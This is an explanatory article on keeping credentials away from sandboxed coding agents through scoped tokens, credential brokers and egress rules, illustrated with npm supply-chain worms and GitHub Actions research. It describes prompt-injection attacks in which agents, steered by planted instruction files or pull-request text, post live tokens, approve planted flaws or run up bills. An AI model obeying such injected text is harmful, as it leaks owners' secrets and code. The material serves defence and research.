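# Short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials for sandboxed coding agents

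## Why is it risky to give a coding agent credentials?

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a software project with little supervision. A developer gives it a task, such as fixing a bug, and the model works on it in a loop. At each step, a program sends the model its context, which is all the text the model has to work from: the task, earlier messages, the files it has opened and the output of the commands it has run. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request for the program to do something such as read a file or run a shell command. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the context and starts the next step. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with conventional software, in which programmers largely fix the workflow in advance. An agent chooses its next action based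 on its input, so anyone who can write part of that input has some influence over what the agent does.

Developers therefore often run the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses they can reach. Some sandboxes are operating-system restrictions on single commands, and others are whole virtual machines. According to Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, the operating system enforces these limits on the running process, so they hold no matter what the model runs. But an agent that can reach nothing outside its sandbox cannot finish much software work. It has to send code to a code host and download packages, and the services involved require a credential, which is proof that a request comes from someone entitled to make it.

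### The credentials that one small task needs

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a private repository. The agent copies the repository into its sandbox and installs the project's dependencies, which include public packages and a private package from the developer's company. It edits the code until the test passes, pushes the change to a new branch, and opens a pull request so that a colleague can review the change before anyone merges it into the main code. Neither the developer nor the agent knows that one of the public packages is malicious.

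| Credential | What the task needs from it | What a broad version also permits |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's key | Sending the context to the model at each step | Running other workloads at the owner's expense |
| Code host token | Reading one repository, pushing one branch, opening one pull request | Reading and changing every repository the developer can reach |
| Package registry token | Downloading one private package | Publishing new versions of the company's packages |
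| Cloud credential | At most, reading some test data | Reading or deleting production data |

Most of these are bearer tokens, credentials that work for whoever presents them. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the internet standard for their use, define a bearer token by the fact that anyone who possesses it can use it in any way that any other possessor can. The server does not ask for proof of a further cryptographic key, so a copy is as good as the original. (Some cloud providers issue a secret key that signs each request instead. A thief who copies the signing key is in the same position.)

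Scope and expiry limit what someone can do with a bearer token. The scope is the set of operations and resources the token permits, and a server can refuse a request that goes beyond it. After the token expires, the server rejects it altogether. Jones and Hardt recommend lifetimes of an hour or less. They also recommend that the issuer name the server the token is meant for, so that no other server accepts it. These measures limit the damage from a leak but don't make a leak less likely, and a thief can do anything with a stolen one-hour token that the agent could until it expires.

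### How a build script gets the agent's authority

The easiest way to give an agent credentials is to put them where command-line tools already look, in environment variables or in files in the home directory. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system attaches to a running process. When one process starts another, the new process ordinarily receives a copy of all these variables. If the agent's program starts a shell, the shell starts a package manager, and the package manager starts an installation script, a token that the developer set for the agent's program reaches all of them. The script can usually read credentials stored in files too, because operating systems usually decide which files a process may read based on its user account, and the script runs under the same account as the agent.

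This matters because software projects run a lot of other people's code. A build script is code that runs automatically when someone installs, builds or tests a project or one of its dependencies. The documentation for version 11 of npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, lists several scripts that run during installation, including "preinstall", "install" and "postinstall". Disabling these scripts reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the test suite still has to load the packages, and loading a package runs its code.

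Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call authority of this kind ambient authority, meaning authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". Their example is Unix file permissions. A program that opens a file presents no credential with the request, which succeeds or fails depending on the user account. They add that systems built on access lists in practice distinguish between user accounts, but not between processes within an account. The operating system therefore cannot tell the installation script from the agent. A bearer token is strictly different, because a program has to obtain and present it, but this gives no protection when the token is in a file that every process may read.

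A sandbox gives only limited protection against this. According to Anthropic, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default write only to the working directory and a few other places, but they can read nearly the entire computer, including credential files. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to hide, so the sandbox protects only the files and variables that the user names. Any process a command starts runs inside the same sandbox, so nothing separates the agent from the build script. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, part of the manual for the coding agent Codex, describes a setting that limits which environment variables the agent's commands receive, with a filter for names that contain words such as KEY or TOKEN. This is a sensible precaution for credentials the commands don't need, but it can't protect the registry token in the example, because the package manager needs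 that token to fetch the private package.

A well-guarded store protects a secret only until the secret is copied into the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* states that a stored secret, once injected into the environment, is exposed to the code the agent generates.

### Two attackers

Besides planting a malicious package like the one in the example, an attacker can use prompt injection, which is text written to make a model follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker places it where the model will read it, such as in a project's README file, a bug report or a web page. It can work because everything in the context, including the developer's request and a stranger's README, reaches the model as text. Anthropic gives the example of a README with unusual instructions, which Claude Code might incorporate into its actions in ways its operator did not expect. Kim and colleagues list indirect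 prompt injection separately from malicious data that is not a prompt, such as a software package, but attribute both to an "external adversary", who has no direct access to the agent and can only tamper with material it may fetch. They consider this the most constrained of their threat models but also a highly realistic one, and attackers have used both methods.

A prompt injection succeeds only if the model reads the planted text, treats it as an instruction and issues a tool call that does the harm. A malicious build script works without any of these steps. In the example, the agent asks the package manager to install the dependencies, as the task requires. The package manager runs the script, which reads the environment and the home directory. The model sees at most the output after the command finishes, and that output may look ordinary.

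This is why training a model to refuse can help only against prompt injection. Better training can lower the share of injections that succeed, but Anthropic, which designs its models to resist injected instructions, still recommends further layers of defence, such as network controls that block a harmful request outright. The build script gives the model nothing to refuse, because the model's only decision was to install the project's dependencies. A careful model might inspect a package first and notice something wrong, which would be useful, but this is code review and can miss things. Once the script is running, the model's training has no effect on what the script does.

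An attacker can also combine the two attacks. A malicious package can print text during a test run, and that text enters the model's context as a tool result, where it can act as a prompt injection. Even an operator who worries mainly about one attack therefore needs limits that apply whether a request came from the model or from a script, and those limits must be enforced outside both.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

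*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published in 1975, lists eight principles for setting such limits on shared computers. One of them, least privilege, requires every program and every user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In one of the paper's examples, an airline's reservation agents and boarding agents can both make and cancel bookings, but the airline may well let only boarding agents print a flight's passenger list. The principle is chiefly meant to limit the damage from an accident or an error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit after someone misuses a privilege, because fewer programs had that privilege.

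For the agent with the failing test, least privilege allows what is in the middle column of the table and nothing in the right-hand column. OpenAI applies the same principle to the key that a sandbox needs to connect to OpenAI's service. Code that the agent writes can read this key, but OpenAI lets the key do nothing except connect environments, and tells developers to keep the more powerful application key elsewhere. Saltzer and Schroeder also mention passwords that expire on a set date or after a set number of uses, which shortens the useful life of a compromised password, and single-use passwords that the user crosses off a list.

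Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that this requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request, which bearer tokens do not provide. In the example, the code host checks the token on every request, but this establishes only that the request carries the developer's authority. The request could have come from the agent, the installation script, or a stranger who had obtained a copy of the token earlier.

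Under a third principle, fail-safe defaults, designers start from no access and then list what they permit. Claude Code's sandbox follows this principle for the network, where the list of allowed domains starts empty. But it allows file reads by default, so a credential stays readable unless someone remembers to block it.

### The confused deputy

Narrow privileges do not remove the risk, because a program can still use a privilege it rightly holds on behalf of the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case, which Hardy calls a nearly true story, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept statistics on its own use in a file in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was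 in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to files in the system directory, but some users have legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file, but other files are sensitive too, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the operators added the permission. Hardy argues that the compiler "serves two masters", with some authority from the user and some from the operators, and cannot state which authority it is using for a given file. His remedy is a capability, a single token that identifies one file and authorizes writing to it. The user would have to supply a capability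 for the output file, and this user would have had none for the billing file.

A coding agent is a deputy of this sort. Its authority comes from the developer, but its instructions come from both the developer and whoever wrote the files it reads. An agent without credentials can do little harm after reading a hostile README, but, like the compiler, it becomes dangerous when someone gives it more authority, in this case a token. The agent is harder to secure than the compiler in one respect, because any sentence in its context could redirect it, whereas the only compiler input that mattered was the file name.

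### Theft and misuse

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a proposed protocol for how agents use secrets, uses the term "authorization by exposure" for the common arrangement in which a developer lets an agent act by placing a reusable secret within its reach. The paper treats this as a confused-deputy problem with the added requirement that the deputy, here the agent, must not acquire reusable authority at all. In its model, an attacker can succeed through extraction, which means obtaining the secret, or through misuse, which means causing the outside service to carry out an operation the user did not authorize. In the paper's opening example, a README steers an agent with a GitHub token into pushing code to a public repository, so harm can begin without the attacker obtaining the token.

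The usual defense against credential extraction is a credential broker, a trusted service outside the sandbox that holds or issues credentials and controls which requests may use them. The agent sends its request without the real credential, and the broker adds it before forwarding the request. This is meant to prevent credential theft, which is copying a credential so that it can be used outside the sandbox. It still leaves the risk of misuse through the broker, which is making harmful requests that the broker authenticates, without obtaining the credential.

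In the running example, without a broker, the malicious package reads the code host token and sends it to the attacker. The attacker can then use it from any computer, on every repository within its scope, until it expires or the developer revokes it, even if the sandbox has been deleted. With a broker, the package finds no token to copy, but it can still send requests from inside the sandbox, such as one asking the code host to overwrite a branch. If the broker's rules allow the request, the broker attaches the developer's credential to it, so the broker is now the confused deputy. The attacker loses access when the sandbox closes, but the effects of those requests may remain.

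Theft of a credential is usually worse than misuse inside the sandbox, because a thief can use the credential outside the sandbox and after the task ends. But misuse can sometimes do more damage. A single request that publishes a malicious version of a popular package can harm thousands of other projects, while a stolen token that can read one repository for ten more minutes may do its owner very little harm.

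The two dangers call for separate controls. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the hosted version of Claude Code uses both. To deal with theft, the service keeps the real git credentials (those for the code host) out of the sandbox. It also inspects what the agent is trying to push and verifies, for example, that it goes only to the branch configured for the task. Without that check, a script in the sandbox could push to any branch that the hidden credential covers. Even with it, the malicious package can add its own changes to the permitted branch, and the colleague who reviews the pull request has to notice them.

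## How have attackers obtained credentials from coding agents and build scripts?

In 2025 and 2026, attackers repeatedly planted scripts in packages on npm's public registry and used them to collect developers' credentials, as the malicious package in the example does. These scripts run the same way whether a person or a coding agent starts the installation. Attacks that go through the agent itself are newer, and the most detailed evidence about them comes from experiments.

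### The Nx compromise

On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with about six million weekly installs. Strumpflohner traces the attack to GitHub Actions in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account. GitHub Actions is a service of the code host GitHub that runs commands automatically when something happens in a repository, such as a new pull request. Each set of commands is a workflow, and the machine that executes it is a runner. One Nx workflow checked the titles of pull requests, including those from strangers, and a flaw let an attacker run commands by putting them in a title.

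GitHub gives each workflow run a token for the repository. Nx had kept an old default setting that let this token write to the repository, while GitHub's newer default allows only reading. The attacker used the token to create a branch with an altered script and then start the project's publishing workflow on that branch. That workflow had access to the team's npm token, which the altered script sent to the attacker.

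The malicious versions stayed on npm for four hours. Their installation script searched each computer for sensitive data and tried to use AI tools it found there, such as Claude and Gemini. According to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*, the stolen data included npm and GitHub tokens, API keys, cryptocurrency wallets and the SSH keys developers use to log in to servers and code hosts. The script used GitHub's command-line program to upload the data to public GitHub repositories.

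Two days later, the attackers began using the stolen tokens to log in to victims' GitHub accounts and make private repositories public, according to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*. TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* reports at least 6,700 exposed repositories, some of which contained more credentials.

Nx no longer stores an npm token. It now uses trusted publishing, in which npm recognises a particular workflow and gives it a short-lived credential when it needs to publish. Someone on the Nx team must also approve each release using two-factor authentication.

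### Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop

Three weeks after the Nx attack, a worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud automated what the Nx attackers had done in stages. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that over 500 packages were compromised. The worm looked for GitHub tokens and for keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, and sent them to the attacker's server and to a public GitHub repository. It then logged in to npm as the compromised developer, added its code to other packages and published them.

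A descendant of this worm, ChainDrop, appeared on August 4, 2026. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reports 444 poisoned packages and 2,212 poisoned versions in under four hours. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the packages had a combined two billion monthly installs.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, took the worm apart and listed where it looked for credentials:

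- files in the home directory and in projects, including settings for npm, git and cloud services, SSH keys and command histories
- the settings and login data of AI coding tools
- the internal addresses from which cloud machines obtain temporary credentials
- the memory of the GitHub Actions runner, which can hold secrets that never reach a file

The last two gave the worm access even to short-lived credentials. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) reported in September that the Shai-Hulud family had widened its search to 469 locations.

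The ChainDrop worm used a stolen npm token to find every package the account could publish, add itself to each one and republish them all. The original code in each package kept working, so a developer who installed one would see nothing unusual. The worm also posted stolen GitHub tokens in public commits, where other copies of it could find and use them. It added entries to the project settings for the editor VS Code and for Claude Code that were meant to run the worm again when someone opened the project or started an agent session. In the copy that Unit 42 analysed, only the VS Code entry worked.

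The first eleven packages were compromised differently. Likhith found that the attacker had taken over a maintainer's GitHub account and didn't need an npm token. The attacker pushed malicious code and announced a release, and the project's workflow published it through trusted publishing. The packages carried valid provenance, a signed record of the commit and workflow that produced them. The record was accurate, but the maintainer had not authorized the commit. Trusted publishing, which Nx had adopted after its own compromise, removes the stored token, but anyone who can start the release workflow can still publish. Nx's second measure, requiring a person to approve each release, addresses that gap.

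### Attacks through the agent

Many projects now run a coding agent inside GitHub Actions to review pull requests or sort issues, which are bug reports and requests that usually anyone can submit. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes Clinejection, a real attack on such an agent. The attacker put a prompt injection in an issue and tampered with a cache of build files to reach the project's release workflow, which led to an unauthorized package release.

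*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks on live GitHub workflows. For each test, the researchers' software creates a temporary repository with a real workflow, submits the attack and lets GitHub run the workflow. If the attack should leave a trace, such as a token in a comment, the software checks for it through GitHub's interface. A language model judges the quality of reviews, and the researchers checked its reported verdicts by hand.

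The tests covered eleven attack scenarios on five workflows, with agents from four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline), and each case was run five times. At least one high-severity attack succeeded against each provider in the tested configurations. Of the 23 pairings of an attack with a workflow, 15 succeeded against at least one model, including 5 of the 10 aimed at credentials. The 13 pairings not aimed at credentials were meant to make the agent overlook a planted security flaw, list private repositories or run up the owner's model bill.

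The researchers ran each case on GitHub five times and got the same result every time, but they calculated that an attack that failed all five times could still have a true success rate as high as 43%. They also changed one setting in Google's workflow to make the repository's secrets available when an outsider submits a pull request. Google documents this option with a security warning.

How the attacker's text reached the models strongly affected whether they complied. Six of the nine models refused every theft or manipulation attempt placed in a pull request's description or in an issue. Projects also keep instruction files for agents, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent's program loads as guidance from the project's owner. An outsider can add such a file to a pull request. The workflow then copies the pull request's files to the runner before the agent starts, so the agent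 receives the outsider's text as if it came from the owner. Seven of the nine models, including the newest Gemini model, complied with both attacks delivered this way. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, resisted both.

This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. The program labels a stranger's file as the owner's before the model reads it, so the model cannot reliably distinguish it from the owner's own files. Two instruction-file attacks on Claude Code exploited the same weakness on other platforms, succeeding in all five runs on both GitLab and Hugging Face.

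### The token that the checkout step leaves on disk

An attacker who persuaded the model could steal a credential only if the agent could reach it, which depended on where the platform had stored it. A workflow normally begins with a checkout step, which copies the repository onto the runner. By default, GitHub's checkout step also writes the run's GitHub token to disk so that later git commands can use it.

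The sandboxes in these workflows blocked some thefts. Isbarov and colleagues describe a sandbox that removed the token from the environment variables of the agent's commands, and network rules that blocked connections to outside servers. Three simpler attempts failed against these limits. But the agent could still read files, including the one with the token, and post a review comment. In OpenAI's workflow, an older model, GPT-4o mini, followed an instruction in a pull request's description and posted the live token in a public comment. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 refused the same request.

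Google's workflow configures the checkout step not to keep the token, so this attack could not read it there, whatever the model did. The researchers instead targeted the key to Google's model service. The agent's program did not pass this key to the commands it started, but those commands could still read it from the program's own process. All three Gemini models refused to fetch the key when the request was in a pull request's description but fetched it when the request was in an instruction file.

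### Why simulated tests missed these thefts

Researchers usually test agents against prompt injection in simulators, which imitate the tools and return made-up results. Isbarov and colleagues ran their attacks through three simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, and compared the simulators' verdicts with live results for 69 attack channels, each a combination of attack, model and task. In the live runs, 14 channels worked and 55 failed.

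AgentDojo classed 10 of the 14 working attacks (71.4%) as safe and predicted success for 8 of the 55 that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail, so they missed all 14 working ones. Their predictions still matched the live results more often than AgentDojo's (79.7% versus 73.9%) because most of the attacks failed.

The errors come from what the simulators leave out. When a model obeyed the attacker and looked for the token, the simulated shell returned nothing because no checkout step had written one there, so the simulator recorded a failed attack. Conversely, AgentDojo did not enforce the real sandbox's limits on variables and network connections, so some attacks worked only in simulation. The simulators' designers did not set out to model build runners, and the 71.4% figure is rough because there were only 14 working attacks (the 95% interval is 45% to 88%).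 Even so, a good score in a simulator is weak evidence that a deployed agent's credentials are safe.

Even a live test can mislead if it is run from the wrong account. One attack moved a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs when the researchers submitted it as the repository's owner. When they submitted it as an outsider, the workflow never started, because it checks a field that GitHub leaves empty in that case. The researchers dropped the attack from their results.

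### What the countermeasures cost

Isbarov and colleagues then tested defences against the nine scenarios that arrive through pull requests. They also gave the agent five ordinary review tasks to see which ones each defence broke.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Checkout step does not keep the token | 5 | 6 |
| Fewer tools, without general shell access | 4 | 5 |
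| Markdown files removed before the agent starts | 4 | 3 |
| Agent runs only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| Agent may advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |
| Token not kept, fewer tools and no Markdown files | 4 | 2 |
| The same three plus trusted authors only | 3 | 0 |

Only the first defence works without losing useful functionality. It is a one-line change that removes the GitHub token from the disk, but it does not protect the Gemini key. Restricting the agent's tools blocked the tested thefts of both credentials, but also prevented a review task that needed a shell. Removing Markdown files, the format of the instruction files, also discards legitimate documentation changes, and it may stop working because providers keep adding other file types that can instruct an agent. The filter on authors refuses automatic review to outsiders, which defeats the purpose for a project that depends on their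 contributions.

Some attacks did not depend on getting a credential out of the runner. Four of the nine persuaded the agent to approve code with a planted flaw, and restricting the agent's tools had no effect on them. Another used a very long pull request to maximize the agent's use of paid model time, which cost the owner $1.11 per request. This attack worked even against Claude Opus 4.7.

A project can also require a maintainer to approve each workflow run from an outsider. This stops every attack in the study if the maintainer refuses, but an approved run leaves the agent as exposed as before. The study tested only five ordinary tasks, so its estimates of how many tasks would be lost are rough. A project whose agent needs the shell for most of its work would lose far more than one task in five.

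### How common the weakness is

*GitInject* shows that the attacks work on particular workflows. Wang and colleagues looked across GitHub for the same kind of weakness, which they call Agentic Workflow Injection. They first examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions, which are ready-made components that a workflow can call. Of these, 453 accept text that becomes part of a model's prompt, but only 21 let a project control who may trigger the model.

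Researchers distinguish two patterns. In "Prompt-to-Agent", an outsider's text enters the prompt of an agent with tools, and the agent does the harm. In "Prompt-to-Script", the text influences the model's answer, and an ordinary script later acts on that answer. A workflow in the repository of OpenAI's Codex contained both. It gave the title and body of each new issue to an agent that anyone could trigger, and a later script applied whatever labels the agent proposed. A Prompt-to-Script attack can work even when the model has no tools, because the script has the authority to act.

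The researchers built TaintAWI to find such cases by reading workflow files without running them. It tracks text that outsiders control through prompts, answers and scripts, and reports any path that leads to a sensitive operation without being blocked by an access check. It reported 519 vulnerabilities across 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. The researchers reviewed all of them by hand and judged 496 exploitable, of which 343 were previously unknown. Of the 496, 419 were Prompt-to-Script and 103 were Prompt-to-Agent, including 26 that were both. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases by the time of writing.

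Four other scanners each raised between 831 and 2,079 alerts but found at most 78 of the 496 cases. They missed every case that was purely Prompt-to-Script because they do not follow an outsider's influence through the model's answer. The comparison favours TaintAWI, since all 496 cases come from its own reports. When the researchers checked 400 alerts that only the other scanners had raised, they found 13 real vulnerabilities that TaintAWI had missed.

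The count of 496 probably somewhat overestimates the attacks that would work today, because the researchers reviewed workflow files, and a platform rule can stop an attack that looks workable, as the release-label attack in *GitInject* shows. Of the 496 cases, 393 use a single action, ai-inference. Many projects had copied the same flawed example. GitHub corrected one of its official templates in February 2026, but 93 of TaintAWI's 519 reports were for workflows still using the old version.

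### Which controls would have stopped these attacks

No credential broker was in place in these incidents and experiments, so the entries below are inferences from how each attack worked.

| Attack | Credential broker | Narrower scope | Egress policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of Nx's publishing token | Prevents the copy, but the script could still ask to publish | Stops it, with a read-only workflow token | Depends on where the script sent the token |
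| Nx script on developers' computers | Prevents theft of the credentials it holds | Limits which repositories a thief can expose | Fails if the script may upload to GitHub |
| Spread of Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop | Prevents theft of the npm token | Stops republishing, with a download-only token | Blocks the attacker's servers but not uploads to GitHub |
| ChainDrop's first eleven packages | No effect | Little effect, since the attacker controlled the account | No effect |
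| Token thefts in *GitInject* | Prevents them | Limits what a thief can do | Fails, since the token leaves in a permitted comment |
| Misleading reviews in *GitInject* | No effect | Prevents an automatic merge, but not a bad review | No effect |
| Agentic Workflow Injection | Little effect | Stops many cases, if the scope is specific enough | Little effect |

A credential broker helps most against attacks that require a copy of the credential. The Nx attackers, for example, needed one to expose private repositories two days after the malicious packages appeared. The broker must run outside the runner, because ChainDrop and the Gemini attack both took secrets from the memory of another process on the same machine.

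An egress policy, which sets the outgoing connections a sandbox may make, offers limited protection because a lot of stolen data left through GitHub. CISA advised organizations to block the domains of one service that Shai-Hulud used. ChainDrop's operator switched to a new domain on the day of the attack, which defeats a list of forbidden addresses. A list of permitted addresses would have blocked both the old and new domains, but a coding agent usually needs GitHub on that list. Unit 42 recommends blocking both the attacker's domains and the uploads to GitHub. Blocking the uploads requires a rule that checks what a request does as well as where it goes.

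Agentic Workflow Injection is mostly misuse of authority that the workflow already has. Of the 496 cases, 391 involved changes through GitHub's own interface, such as editing an issue, and only 4 involved outgoing network traffic. Scope is the relevant control, but it has to be very specific. In an official example workflow for Google's Gemini agent, a script checked that the labels proposed by the model were valid but not that the issue number belonged to the issues under review, so an attacker could use their own issue to change the labels on someone else's. Google has since fixed the example, which had been copied or adapted in more than 100 other workflows.

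## How can an agent use a credential it never holds?

The thefts described so far worked because malicious code, or an agent following an attacker's instructions, could read a credential. A credential broker keeps the credential out of the sandbox, but the agent's ordinary tools, such as git and npm, still have to work. Most brokers therefore intercept the sandbox's outgoing requests and add the credential to those their rules permit.

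### One request through a broker

The agent in the running example finishes by opening a pull request with a command-line tool, which sends an HTTPS request to api.github.com. Without a broker, the tool would read the developer's token from an environment variable or a file and put it in the request's Authorization header.

A sandbox that uses a broker should have no other route to the outside. On Linux, Anthropic's Claude Code gives sandboxed commands a separate network with no outside connection, so they can reach only a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes requests on. Tools such as npm and git find the proxy through environment variables. A malicious script can ignore the variables, but its connections then fail. A script that got around the broker would still not obtain the developer's token, but it could use any credential left in the sandbox by mistake and send out the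 company's source code.

The tool sends a placeholder or no credential at all, and a broker adds the real one to the request. The broker in Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* writes the whole header, so the tool doesn't need to send a credential. But some tools, such as GitHub's command-line program, refuse to run without one. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (2026) gets past that program's check in Google's hosted sandboxes by setting the token to "dummy". Other brokers use the placeholder to find where the credential belongs. In an example from Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*, the request contains the text `__github_token__`, which the broker replaces with the real token. A stolen placeholder is useless because no outside service accepts it.

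The broker also has to identify which sandbox sent a request so that it can apply the right credentials and rules. Vercel lets customers forward requests to their own proxy and attaches a signed token naming the team, project and sandbox. The customer's proxy should check that the token also names the proxy's own address, because otherwise it might accept a token that Vercel issued for a different proxy. These checks don't distinguish the agent from the malicious installation script, so the broker has to treat their requests alike.

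HTTPS hides the contents of a request from everything between the tool and GitHub, including the broker. To add a header, the broker has to act as the endpoint of the tool's encrypted connection and open a second one to GitHub. The tool would normally reject this connection because it requires a certificate for api.github.com from an authority it trusts. The operator therefore creates a private certificate authority and adds it to the sandbox's list of trusted authorities, and the broker uses it to issue a certificate for api.github.com. Vercel creates a separate authority for each sandbox and decrypts only connections to domains whose rules require it.

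Now the broker can compare the request with its rules. A Vercel rule can specify the path, query parameters, headers and method, such as GET for reading or POST for creating something. To allow the pull request, the developer could permit only POST requests to one repository's pull-request path. The first matching rule applies. A request that matches no rule still goes through, without the credential, unless the developer adds a last rule that rejects everything else. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* describes a proxy that refuses requests that no rule allows. It let an agent read from GitHub's interface but blocked an attempt to create a file, and logged the reason.

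If the request passes, the broker puts the real token in the header, sends the request to GitHub, and returns the response to the tool.

### Why each credential needs a fixed destination

For each credential, the broker needs a list of the hosts that may receive it. If the broker replaced the placeholder in every outgoing request, the malicious package could send the placeholder to the attacker's server, and the broker would insert the real token on the way. The attacker would then have the token, even though it was never in the sandbox.

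This list is separate from the list of hosts that the sandbox may contact. An agent may need to read documentation on twenty websites, none of which should receive a GitHub token. For its hosted sandboxes, OpenAI requires developers to fill in both lists when they restrict network access. Claude Code's local sandbox has a similar feature, but the list for each credential is optional. If the user leaves it out, the proxy will send the real credential to any domain the sandbox may contact. This default is risky because any domain the user later allows for another purpose can also receive the token.

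Limiting a broker to approved hosts doesn't fully protect a token, because many services let users publish text. If a broker replaced placeholders anywhere in a request to GitHub, a script could post the placeholder as a comment on a public issue, and the broker would publish the token. Docker's sandboxes run agents on a developer's own computer. In August 2026, Docker's *Manage credentials* described a proxy that replaced the placeholder for a custom secret anywhere in a request to an approved host. Docker now replaces it only in the headers configured for that secret, and only over HTTPS.

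Some services, such as private registries, can tell the client to get a token from another address, and the client then sends its credential there. A broker that followed such instructions without checking would let a malicious registry choose where the credential goes. Docker's proxy accepts a token address if it is on the registry's own host or if the registry and address are a well-known pair, such as Docker Hub's. The user must approve any other address in advance, and the match must be exact, including any final slash.

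Who can edit the lists also matters, because a repository may contain agent settings files written by an attacker. Claude Code therefore accepts instructions to substitute a credential only from the user, an administrator or the command line, not from the repository's files. Docker asks the user to approve the credentials and domains that a third-party configuration requests. If the sandbox starts unattended and nobody has approved them, it runs without the credentials.

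Even when a credential is bound to its destination, an attacker can still supply their own. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how the proxy for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, now rejects any key for Anthropic's service except the session's own.

### Logins and other responses that contain tokens

So far the broker has changed only requests, but new tokens arrive in responses. When a user signs in to a service through OAuth, the service returns an access token and often a refresh token. If the agent's program signs in from inside the sandbox and the broker passes the response along unchanged, the tokens end up in the sandbox. The refresh token is usually more valuable to a thief, who can keep exchanging it for new access tokens after the first one expires.

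Docker's proxy intercepts the first sign-in and each later token refresh. It keeps the real tokens on the developer's computer and gives the sandbox a placeholder. It rejects sign-ins and refreshes over unencrypted HTTP. The proxy has to recognise the tokens in the response, so Docker supports only services that return the refresh token in a field with the standard name. A configuration can switch interception off, which lets the real tokens enter the sandbox. In August 2026, Docker warned that interception did not yet work for third-party agents, and that a login inside the sandbox would store the real token there.

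A broker can handle the login for the agent. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a store outside the sandbox that holds OAuth credentials and refreshes them when they expire. Posta's *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* describes a gateway that also handles first-time logins. When the agent first calls a service that needs the user's consent, the gateway refuses the call and returns a URL. The user opens the URL and approves access, the gateway stores the resulting tokens, and the agent repeats its call.

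An ordinary response can leak a credential too, for example when an error message repeats the request's headers. When Docker's proxy inserts a custom secret into a request, it searches the response for that secret, including in several common encodings, and masks it. Docker warns that this can't catch everything. A service might split the secret across two fields, for instance. Masking can also make a response unreadable to the program.

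### How the published designs differ

Brokers differ mainly in what the sandbox holds and how closely they can examine a request. On Vercel, developers write rules from a fixed set of conditions, whereas Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* describes trusted code, written by developers, that intercepts each request and can block it, reroute it or add a credential.

| Design | What the sandbox holds | What the broker can check |
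|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the web, for git | A credential made for the git proxy | Repository and branch |
| Anthropic's Managed Agents, for command-line tools | A placeholder | Host |
| Docker Sandboxes | A placeholder | Host and header |
| Vercel Sandbox | No credential needed | Host, path, method, query and headers |
| Cloudflare Sandbox | No credential needed | Whatever the developer's code tests |

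The git proxy for Claude Code on the web is the most specialised of these. In the running example, the agent runs an ordinary git push, which sends the new commits to the proxy with a scoped credential that Anthropic created for this purpose. The proxy checks the credential, the repository and the branch before it attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the push. If the malicious package tries to push to the main branch, the proxy blocks the push.

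The package can still copy the scoped credential and send it to the attacker. GitHub would not accept the credential, so the attacker would have to use it through the proxy, which would apply the same branch check. Infisical recommends that a broker accept connections only from the private network where the agent runs, so outsiders can't send requests through it.

A general-purpose broker would have trouble with this check. When git pushes over HTTPS, it uses the same URL for every branch of a repository and puts the branch name in the request body. A rule about hosts, methods and paths can block all pushes to a repository but can't limit them to one branch, so the broker has to be able to parse git's push requests.

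Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for running agents that other companies build. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the first version kept credentials in the same container as the code that Claude wrote, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker with those tokens could have started new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered narrower tokens but did not want to rely on them, because choosing a safe scope means guessing what a model can't do with a limited token, and models keep improving. Instead, it moved the credentials to where the code Claude writes can't reach them.

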